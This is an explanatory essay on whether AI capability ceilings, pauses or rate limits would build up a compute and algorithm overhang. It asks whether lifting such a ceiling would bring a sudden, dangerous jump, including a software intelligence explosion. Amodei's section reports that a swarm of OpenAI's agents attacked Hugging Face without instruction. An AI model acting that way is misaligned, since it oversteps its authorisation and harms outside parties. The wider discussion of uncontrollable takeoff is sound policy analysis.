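# Overhang Under AI Capability Ceilings: What Accumulates, and What Happens When the Ceiling Is Lifted

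## What capability ceilings, rate limits and overhang are

Suppose the world's governments agree that for three years no company may build an AI system more capable than the best one that exists today. The rule restricts only AI systems, so chip factories keep running, and each generation of chips is faster than the last. Researchers keep looking for better ways to train models and test their ideas on small ones. When the rule expires, the best AI system is about as capable as it was at the start, but the companies own far more computing power, know more about how to use it, and are allowed to use all of it at once.

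By then, an overhang has opened, which is the gap between what developers could build with the available chips and methods and what a rule lets them build. Some writers on AI policy fear that closing it would bring several years' worth of progress in a few months. In that case, a rule that governments adopted for safety might leave the world worse off than no rule. Others think this fear is mistaken, or that a differently designed rule would avoid the problem. The dispute is hard to follow without a few definitions because the people in it use several terms loosely.

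### Ceilings, pauses and rate limits

A capability ceiling is a rule that no AI system may exceed a fixed level of capability. Capability is hard to write into law, so a ceiling may instead apply to a proxy, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest training runs take more than 10^26 FLOP.

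A pause is a ceiling at the level already reached, and its advocates usually mean it to be temporary. The three-year rule above is a pause. Other proposed ceilings are higher. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, in Casar's words "AI too powerful for humans to control". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has called for a prohibition on superintelligence that is "not lifted before" certain conditions hold. The newsletter *AISN 65: Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* reproduces the call and reports more than 50,000 signatories. A ceiling well above present systems changes little until the best systems come near it, so no overhang forms before then.

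A rate limit restricts how much capability, or a proxy for it, may rise per unit of time. For example, a law might let the maximum size of a training run double each year. The phrase "pacing the frontier", common since the summer of 2026, refers to both ceilings and rate limits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) covers policies ranging from a temporary pause to a cap that rises over time.

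The effect of a rule also depends on which activity it restricts. A company that is allowed to train a powerful model but not release it still learns how to make the next one, according to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). Elon Musk has suggested a similar arrangement. He thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). The gap would then be between the systems people use and finished systems inside the companies, which could be released without further training once the restriction ended.

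### Effective compute

A model's capability depends on training methods as well as training compute. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a system would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. Nobody knows exactly, but it would have been weaker because researchers in 2018 had worse methods. The amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields is called algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which puts gains in chips and methods on one scale.

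Suppose the best model at the start of the three-year freeze took 10^26 FLOP to train. During the freeze, more and faster chips make a training run ten times as large affordable, and researchers find methods that achieve the same results with a tenth of the compute.

| | Start of the freeze | Three years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute developers could use | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10 times |
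| Algorithmic efficiency (start = 1) | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| Effective compute | 10^26 | 10^28 | 100 times |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the overhang here is two orders of magnitude of effective compute, one from chips and one from methods. Orders of magnitude are convenient here because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

The overhang is smaller if the rule limits training compute instead of capability. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, developers may still apply every improvement in method, and after three years their best legal model has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP. The overhang is one order of magnitude, because only the chips have gone unused. However, capability has risen under the ceiling. To hold it constant, a regulator would have to lower the permitted compute as methods improved, in this example to 10^25 FLOP by the end of the third year.

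The trend pace is the speed at which effective compute would grow if no rule restricted it, which in the example is two orders of magnitude every three years. Delay is how far AI capability is behind its unrestricted path at a given date, measured in months or years. Catch-up is progress faster than the trend pace after a restriction ends, which moves capability back towards that path.

Delay and overhang are different quantities, although they match in the table, where the overhang equals three years of growth at the trend pace. Suppose investors stop paying for new data centres because nobody may train a larger model, so the compute available for training stays at 10^26 FLOP. The delay at the end of the freeze is still three years, but the overhang under a capability ceiling is only one order of magnitude, all of it from better methods. Even if developers used it overnight, they would recover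 a year and a half and remain a year and a half behind. A freeze can therefore cause a long delay and a small overhang, and much of the dispute is about whether it would.

### Why the usual unit is training compute

AI Impacts defines overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and a policy allowed it, especially by scaling up training compute. Its essay suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. Capability has no natural unit. Test scores stop being informative once systems get nearly everything right, and nobody can say what it would mean for one system to be twice as capable as another. The operations used in training can be counted, and many proposed rules would restrict them.

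Training compute is counted in factors of ten, rather than plain FLOP, because its returns diminish. An extra 10^26 FLOP matters a good deal to a run of 10^26 but hardly at all to a run of 10^28. For language models, each tenfold increase has tended to cut prediction error by a roughly similar proportion. Chips and spending have also grown exponentially, so a given number of orders of magnitude corresponds, very roughly, to a given number of years.

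AI Impacts acknowledges that this measure leaves out what developers learn from smaller training runs. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a developer who had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Two overhangs with the same amount of unused compute might therefore release different amounts of capability, depending on how much practice the developers had missed.

### The older meaning of the word

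People discussing AI used the term "overhang" before anyone was proposing ceilings, but with a different meaning. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that computers might keep getting cheaper for decades while the software for general intelligence proved very hard to write. When somebody finally wrote it, there would be a "computing overhang", a huge stock of cheap machines that could run copies of the new system. Nick Bostrom made a similar point about "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014), as one reason why AI might advance quickly from human level to far beyond it.

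In that older scenario, the gap exists because chips are plentiful but nobody yet knows the right method. Here, developers have a method that works, but a rule stops them from applying it at full scale. Nobody can measure the older kind of overhang in advance, because nobody knows how much computing power the undiscovered method will need, and nobody chooses when it is discovered. When a rule causes the overhang, its size can be estimated at least roughly, and a government can have some say in when and how the rule ends.

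The older idea still matters because training a model takes far more chips than running it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' essay guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and could run on about eight, which means the machines that trained it could run 1,250 copies. The same reader noted that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing to train, because it needs more data as well as more arithmetic per word, but only three times as much to run. The gap therefore widens as models grow. The argument about ceilings concerns the first new model after the rule ends, but what that model could do would also depend on how many copies of it the accumulated chips could run.

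### What can go unused

Chips are the most obvious thing to accumulate. Companies would probably use them to run existing models for customers rather than leave expensive processors switched off for three years, so "unused" is a slightly misleading word for them. One version of a pause that the AI Futures Project considers would require companies to use their chips this way. The chips still count toward overhang if developers could switch them to training once the rule allowed it.

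Training methods can also accumulate, because a ceiling on the largest systems does not stop people from thinking or running small experiments. The AI Futures Project concedes that even if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers, their human staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might prepare training data for later use. Developers could apply some of what researchers learned as soon as the rule ended. It is harder to say how much, because the strengths or flaws of some methods only appear at full scale.

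The third resource is the work of AI systems themselves. Better AI systems can speed up the research that produces still better ones, a process called the AI research feedback loop. Forecasters often treat the loop as starting with an AI that fully automates software engineering, which the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder. A ceiling keeps developers from building the systems that would have contributed most to the loop, and the research those systems would have done can't be stockpiled the way chips can. Developers therefore have fewer new methods to apply when the freeze ends. On the other hand, the first stronger system after the freeze would start its own research with more chips than it would otherwise have had. The feedback loop thus reduces what accumulates during the freeze but may also speed up its release afterward, and it is far from clear which effect would be larger.

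### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of late 2026

The argument became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (2023) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included hundreds of prominent AI experts, entrepreneurs and scientists, according to a *Wired* report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*.

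By the summer of 2026, employees of frontier AI companies were making this call in a different form. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 of them, warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress until no one can understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), rightly stresses that the signatories want mechanisms ready for later and are not asking anyone to slow down now.

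Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons are that AI plays a growing part in building its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He adds that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn much from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

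In November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and asks for speed limits on AI self-improvement. According to the fullest account, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own models and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The wait is almost a rate limit, but it restricts only how soon the next step may begin, not how large that step may be. Another of his principles resembles a conditional ceiling, because authorities could block a model that reached a given capability level without matching safeguards.

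It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January, but that the White House may resist. Lawmakers have both a permanent ban and a speed limit before them, so what each would leave behind matters a great deal.

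There are four main positions on that question. Some people think unused chips and methods would accumulate under a ceiling, so lifting it would cause a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. Others reply that little would accumulate, or that developers could put what did accumulate to use only slowly. Advocates of rate limits argue that letting capability rise steadily would avoid the jump. Their critics answer that a rate limit below the trend pace would build up the same overhang and only delay its release.

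## The case that a ceiling stores up a sudden jump

OpenAI made an early version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, a month before the open letter that asked companies to stop training larger models. The company preferred a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans, and thought that a slow "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors would be easier to make safe. A forum discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, reproduces the passage about overhang. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was to build AGI early and have a slow takeoff, partly because an early AGI would come with "less of a compute overhang".

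One reader found this puzzling, since developers in 2023 still had plenty of room to build larger models. Another suggested that OpenAI probably meant that if everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, computers would improve so much that the eventual system might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that ten years of steady research is quite different from a ten-year standstill followed by a rush, even if AGI arrives in ten years either way. Only the standstill resembles a ceiling. A third reader asked why anyone worried about overhang would raise money for chip factories, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later did. That is a fair question about the company's motives, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

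Applied to ceilings, the argument has four premises:

1. Chips and training methods keep improving while the ceiling holds.
2. Developers can put those improvements to use soon after the ceiling ends.
3. The capability of AI systems follows effective compute.
4. A fast rise in capability is more dangerous than a steady rise to the same level.

Proponents of the argument emphasise different premises. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose relied mainly on the growth of chips and the danger of speed, while Matthew Barnett stressed how abruptly developers could use what had accumulated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts algorithms as well as chips. Besides the danger of speed, he warns that the world would have had no practice with weaker systems. The research organisation Forethought gives the most detailed account of how unused chips would produce a jump.

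### What would pile up

Belrose expected that any pause governments adopted would restrict training but not chip research, because graphics processors have many uses besides AI. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

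A factor of 16, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, is not much for a decade. Belrose counted the improvement in each dollar's worth of chips but not the growth in the number of chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026, counts the whole stock. It criticises Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would halt progress in AI software around 2030 but go on building chips (the "dry tinder" of the title). By the project's figures, the world's stock of AI compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until 2033 and more slowly after that. It would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and about 10,000 times larger by 2040.

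Methods would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once.

Some advocates of a pause answer that this describes a failed pause. They think a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was a consensus that continuing was safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions such a proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. They want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. If such a ban worked, little would accumulate while it lasted.

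This is a good reply to the claim that every pause must create an overhang, but Belrose didn't believe that. Her argument was about the pause that governments would probably adopt, which she distinguished from the one an advocate would design. The reply also assumes that governments choose when the ceiling ends. If one of them breaks the agreement, it won't wait for a consensus on safety, and it will have whatever chips the ban left in place.

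### How quickly developers could use it

Barnett thought that capabilities might jump almost overnight once companies could train on all the compute they owned, and that a longer pause would make the jump bigger. He thought that governments might be reluctant to end the pause because they could see the jump coming, and might extend it repeatedly or lift it very slowly. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He was undecided about a brief pause but thought that an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good.

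For Barnett, an overhang is a problem partly because fear of it could keep the ceiling in place. But a government that lifts the ceiling very slowly avoids the overnight jump, so a critic of ceilings can't count both of Barnett's dangers, a lasting ceiling and a sudden jump, against the same policy.

Belrose thought lifting a pause gradually would only partly help. Developers would still gain access to computing power faster than they would have without a pause, because they would be catching up to where they would have been. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule, because the pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up.

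Forethought is more worried about a breach, which would follow no schedule. The government or company that broke the deal would already own the chips and know the banned methods. During the 2030s, more and more countries and companies would reach that position, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another was about to. An overhang could therefore help cause a breach. The AI Futures Project's safeguard is a mutual threat to destroy the data centres of whoever breaks the deal, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out.

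Once the ceiling is lifted, companies could presumably return chips to training that they had put to other work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, "the compute moved rather than stopped" during OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026.

### From compute to capability, and from speed to danger

AI companies have built their strategies on the premise that more compute makes models more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that increasing computational power drives progress in machine intelligence. He said the company began to take this seriously around 2017, after several research projects kept improving as they grew.

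Belrose accepted the premise but stressed that training compute has diminishing returns. She used this to argue that AI would advance gradually if governments left it alone, but it also weakens her warning about a jump. If a tenfold increase in compute brings a moderate improvement, a 16-fold increase after ten years brings only a little more, even if it arrives all at once. The warning is more convincing if the overhang is far larger, or if the extra chips do something besides training a bigger model.

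Those who make this case think speed is dangerous because people need time to notice and correct mistakes. OpenAI wanted to learn from weaker systems so that there would be fewer "one shot to get it right" situations. Belrose believed that almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong aims came from sudden takeoffs. Developers in a slow takeoff can use well-tested systems to help check modestly more powerful successors, but in a sudden takeoff the new system is far more capable than anything they could use to check it.

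*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some time now to have more later. It also notes that a moratorium on large training runs directly enlarges the compute overhang. Anyone who accepts both points will think a ceiling makes the wrong trade, because it gains time while AI systems are fairly weak and loses time when they are strong.

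Bostrom considers when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. On this view, waiting does great harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might be able to prevent most deaths. In his models, the risk of catastrophe falls during a delay before launch because safety research continues. For many settings of the models, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so he does not object to pauses as such.

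Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, its end might bring explosive advances that were riskier than steady progress, and the world would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker AI. (Advocates of a pause reply that people are already adapting to present systems, which would not go away.) In the extreme case, the pause lasts until someone can run a dangerous model on consumer hardware, and by then no government could control it. Bostrom offers these as possibilities without assigning them probabilities, but they matter for his own models. If an overhang grows while the launch is delayed, waiting may raise the risk as well as lower it, and the best delay could be quite different.

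### How unused chips could start a feedback loop

Diminishing returns make it doubtful that a bigger training run alone would cause a dangerous jump. The more serious possibility is that the chips would run AI systems that do research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model of the time could then use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. Once AI systems can do every task in AI software research, each copy is in effect a researcher. The copies discover better methods, which let the same chips run more copies or more capable ones, which then make further discoveries. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps getting faster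 without any new chips.

Suppose a ceiling forbids the model that could do this research, and the stock of chips grows a hundredfold while the ceiling holds. When the ceiling ends, a developer trains the model and can run a hundred times as many copies as it could have at the start, along with many more experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. Forethought calculates from that estimate that the explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and about a day in the second.

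*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out an equation that economists and AI forecasters have used for such loops. Let A be the computing efficiency of AI systems and C the compute devoted to research. The amount of AI labour is then C × A, and A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they get in one another's way. The AI Futures Project's estimate corresponds to a λ of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5.

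The equation is awkward for the overhang argument. Extra chips raise C, which speeds up every step of the loop by the same factor but doesn't change the exponent of A. That exponent determines whether progress accelerates or dies away, so in this simple model, extra chips can't turn a loop that would have died away into an explosion.

AI agents already do part of the work of AI research. Before June 2026, the total running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation was lower than total human working time. By mid-August, The Next Web reports, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But they did very little of the high-level planning, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

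### Whether the loop speeds up or dies away

The answer depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than research gets harder. Forethought's 2025 report describes this with a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software counts as having doubled when output rises as much as it would from a doubling of efficiency.

If one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, then after two months the same chips can run two researchers. How fast efficiency grows after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

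| | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months for each doubling | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Progress is steady | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the bottom row, the times for infinitely many doublings add up to eight months, so the toy model reaches infinite efficiency by then. Real systems would run into physical limits first, but nobody knows how far off those are.

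The available estimates of r are based on past research by humans. The research group Epoch AI found a most likely value of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problem. Such figures leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run, so Forethought adjusted them upward to a range of about 1 to 4.

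That range comes from a period when computing power was growing fast, and some of the discoveries may have depended on that growth. Researchers need chips for experiments, and each new scale of hardware may have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. To allow for this, Forethought lowered its estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range includes 1, so AI research with a fixed stock of chips might or might not accelerate. The estimate is also rough, because Epoch used the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort and measured how efficiently developers could train image-recognition systems. The loop depends more on how efficiently they can run AI researchers.

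*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a newer paper, instead uses r for the exponent of A in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but values under the two definitions are not interchangeable. If researchers never got in one another's way, Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 would correspond to exponents from 0 to 1.5. An exponent of 0 means linear growth.

The 2026 paper also points out that each trip around the loop takes time, because somebody has to design and train the next system. If that time has a minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential but can't become infinite in a finite time. According to the 2025 report, training time will probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

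Training time casts doubt on the one-day explosion. Suppose a year-long explosion consists of six rounds of two months each. If everything ran 600 times faster, each round would take less than two and a half hours, including the training of a new model. More chips shorten a training run only up to a point, because many of its steps have to happen in order. At 25 times the speed, each round would take about two and a half days, which is easier to believe.

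### When the extra chips matter most

According to Forethought, how much this matters depends on what would have happened without the ceiling. If a software explosion was coming anyway and was 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could not make matters much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any such explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the chips that built up under the ceiling could cause an explosion after all, and the risk might rise a great deal. The overhang argument should therefore worry people with moderate risk estimates more than pessimists, but moderates also have less reason to want a ceiling. Forethought remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

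The growth equation treats compute only as a way of running researchers, so extra chips cannot create an explosion in it. The moderate case rests on what the equation leaves out. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and if a million AI researchers have too few, most are waiting for results and adding more researchers achieves little. A hundredfold increase in chips would end the wait, at least until the number of researchers caught up. And if every new scale of hardware really does offer easy improvements, a ceiling on large training runs would leave those improvements unmade until it was lifted. The value of r might then be higher for a while than it would have been with the old stock of chips.

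However, a long ceiling could also make an explosion less likely. Forethought's 2025 report predicts that r will fall as AI software approaches its limits, so an explosion is more likely if AI systems take over AI research early. Ten years of human research under a ceiling would use up some of the remaining discoveries. Developers could apply these all at once when the ceiling ended, but AI systems would then have fewer left to make.

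With enough chips, a ceiling could end in a sharp, dangerous jump even if r is below 1 and the loop dies away. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so five doublings, a roughly 30-fold improvement in AI software, take about 300 days. At 25 times the speed, they would take twelve days, provided that training and testing could keep up.

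## The case that little accumulates or that it is released slowly

A stock of unused chips does not produce a jump by itself. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on overhang, thinks a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two things happen. The rule must end suddenly, or developers must find a way around it, and they must then be able to return to roughly where they would have been. If a rule is stable and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it makes no difference. He divides the problem into four considerations:

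- whether developers catch up after a pause or merely resume their old rate of progress
- whether the rule ends suddenly or governments lift it gradually
- how AI progress affects further AI progress
- how bad it is for progress to come late but fast

People who doubt that a ceiling would cause a jump mostly think developers could not catch up, or would need years to do so.

### Catching up or resuming

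In the catch-up model, progress follows an underlying path, and a developer returns to that path as soon as the rule allows. In the resume model, progress resumes from where it stopped at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves capability permanently two years behind where it would have been without the pause.

Suppose a pause lasts two years and effective compute would otherwise grow by one order of magnitude a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the recent rate at about that level. The table shows the orders of magnitude gained since the pause began. One column covers an intermediate case in which developers move at twice the trend pace until they reach the level they would have reached without the pause.

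| Years since the pause began | No pause | Immediate catch-up | Double pace | Resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (pause ends) | 2 | 0, then 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The catch-up model would be right if progress came from things that keep improving during the pause whatever the developer does, such as chip prices and published methods, and if the developer could use those improvements without practice. The resume model would be right if those things also stopped improving, or if each advance depended on having made the previous one. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models but does not claim to know where. One test is to ask whether a company that attempted a training run far larger than any before it would waste most of the extra compute. If it would, the resume model is closer to the truth.

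Feedback from AI progress is another reason to doubt that developers would fully catch up. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and generate data about how people use them. A developer whose models don't improve for two years loses some of these benefits and can't recover them as soon as the rule ends.

The choice of model also changes what we should expect for a company that pauses alone. If the company can catch up at once, it loses its lead over a rival only while it waits, but if it can only resume from where it stopped, it loses the lead for good. Someone who warns that a pause would end in a sudden jump therefore needs further argument to also claim that a company that paused would never recover its position.

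Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out a case between the two models. In Gan's scenario, going from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything takes 18 months if nobody pauses. Compute doubles every six months with or without a pause, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute used. A developer that pauses for a year at the start has four times as much compute when it resumes, so its research restarts at twice the original speed. By Gan's formula, it then needs about 11 months instead of 18, so it finishes about five months later than it would have without the pause. If compute had stood still during the pause, the developer would have finished a full year late, as in the resume model.

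### Harmful, or less helpful than it seems

The forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 and published later, complains that people who bring up overhang often leave their conclusion unclear. They may mean that a pause would do more harm than good, or only that it would help less than it seems to. The second claim is very different from the first and much easier to defend.

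The cases in the table differ in how much time safety researchers get with better models. Without a pause, they work with steadily improving models for two years before effective compute has grown by two orders of magnitude. In the double-pace case, effective compute reaches that level a year after the pause ends. Researchers gain two years with today's models and lose one year with better ones, so the pause is harmful only if the lost year was worth more than the two they gained. They lose both years with better models if the catch-up is immediate, and neither in the resume model.

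The post's author thinks the claim of harm needs two premises. The first is that most progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, must come from studying models close to superhuman level. The second is that the rebound after a pause is so fast that researchers reach any given level of capability knowing less than they would have without the pause. The author sets the first premise aside and disputes the second. People who expect the most useful research to happen when models are close to superhuman level usually expect that period to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. An overhang would shorten it by much only if developers used the overhang up within months, or a year at most.

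The author doubts that developers could catch up quickly after a pause, because progress needs hardware, algorithms and what the post calls supporting infrastructure, such as tools for running huge training jobs and enough skilled people in one place. A pause would reduce demand for all of these, so companies would invest less in chip design, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to finish it after a pause as they would have without one. The author would be less surprised by a spike in progress if a pause held back only one input while the others kept growing.

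The post also appeals to a presumption that the direct effect of a pause, which is delay, outweighs an indirect effect such as overhang. This is a reasonable default, but it gives the argument little support, because people who worry about overhang have specific reasons for thinking the indirect effect is large.

### What a chip shortage implies

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* calls the 2023 shortage of AI chips "very strong evidence" that a pause would not end in a sharp jump. A commenter asked whether the shortage showed the opposite, since chips would keep improving during the pause and developers would have more of them at the end.

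The commenter imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, released three new generations of graphics card. The RTX 4090 was about four times better at running models than the 3090, so three more improvements of that size would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. The commenter said algorithms have improved even faster than hardware, and another factor of 64 for algorithms would bring the total to 4,096. If the amount the largest developers would spend on a single training run also doubled each year, the total would be eight times larger, or about 32,000.

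The commenter's factor of 32,000 is too high. It is 4.5 orders of magnitude, but at one order of magnitude a year, a three-year pause holds back only three, so the commenter's pause would store up more progress than it prevented. The weakest step is the one about chips. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025, so three generations take closer to six years than three. The trend in computing power per dollar that Nora Belrose cited gives little more than a doubling in three years. Still, three orders of magnitude would be an enormous jump if developers could use them all at once, so correcting the estimate doesn't settle the argument.

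The post's author replied that the shortage happened during a boom. If chip makers were cautious about expanding then, they would presumably be more cautious after their largest customers cut back, especially if the pause lasted ten years. The commenter answered that there are physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories, and that a company with a near-monopoly may hold back output to raise profits. Nvidia also sells to gamers, and demand for running existing models would keep growing even if nobody could train larger ones.

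Both are partly right. In a shortage, customers want more chips than the factories can make. If a pause removed some of those customers, the factories could keep working at full capacity until they had served the rest, so a short pause might hardly reduce the number of chips. But a shortage also limits what developers can do afterwards. They could use the chips that existed when the pause ended, but they couldn't suddenly buy ten times more.

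Other commenters objected, more convincingly, that the post describes a much more thorough pause than anyone is likely to get. One thought that banning only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because existing models are valuable enough to pay for continued work on chips and algorithms. Another doubted that people would stop entering the field unless the pause lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue.

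In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give some support to the post's claim that progress in algorithms would slow along with hardware. They assume that compute for experiments is the main limit on finding better algorithms. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete with 50% reliability. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028, they estimate that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

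To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods were nearly the same within each family. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the model predicts, but the comparison does not test whether the development of new methods is limited by experiments. Even if it is, the effect of a ceiling depends on whether investors keep buying chips. If they stop, methods stall as well and little accumulates. If they continue and the rule forbids only large training runs, developers have plenty of compute for experiments, and methods keep improving.

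### Why release might take years

Even if a large overhang forms, the first model to use it must still be trained. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, and companies typically went one to two years between such models, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). A reader commenting on Jeffrey Heninger's survey of past cases, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, points out that sequential steps limit how fast a technology can advance once work resumes. For example, if a developer must spend a month testing each model before starting on the next, twelve models take at least a year, however many chips the developer has.

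A developer may also be unable to use its chips well at a scale it has never tried. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new techniques that made post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, far more productive. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, time and high-quality data than OpenAI had, so it used them on a smaller model.

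OpenAI had a promising method and a strong commercial motive, but it still could not apply the method at full scale straight away. After a long ceiling, developers would have several untried methods and a much bigger gap in scale to cross. They might also have lost some of the engineers who knew how to manage the largest runs. However, OpenAI's delay was probably months rather than years. Epoch AI also noted that data centres kept growing while training runs did not, so training compute "could come back with a vengeance".

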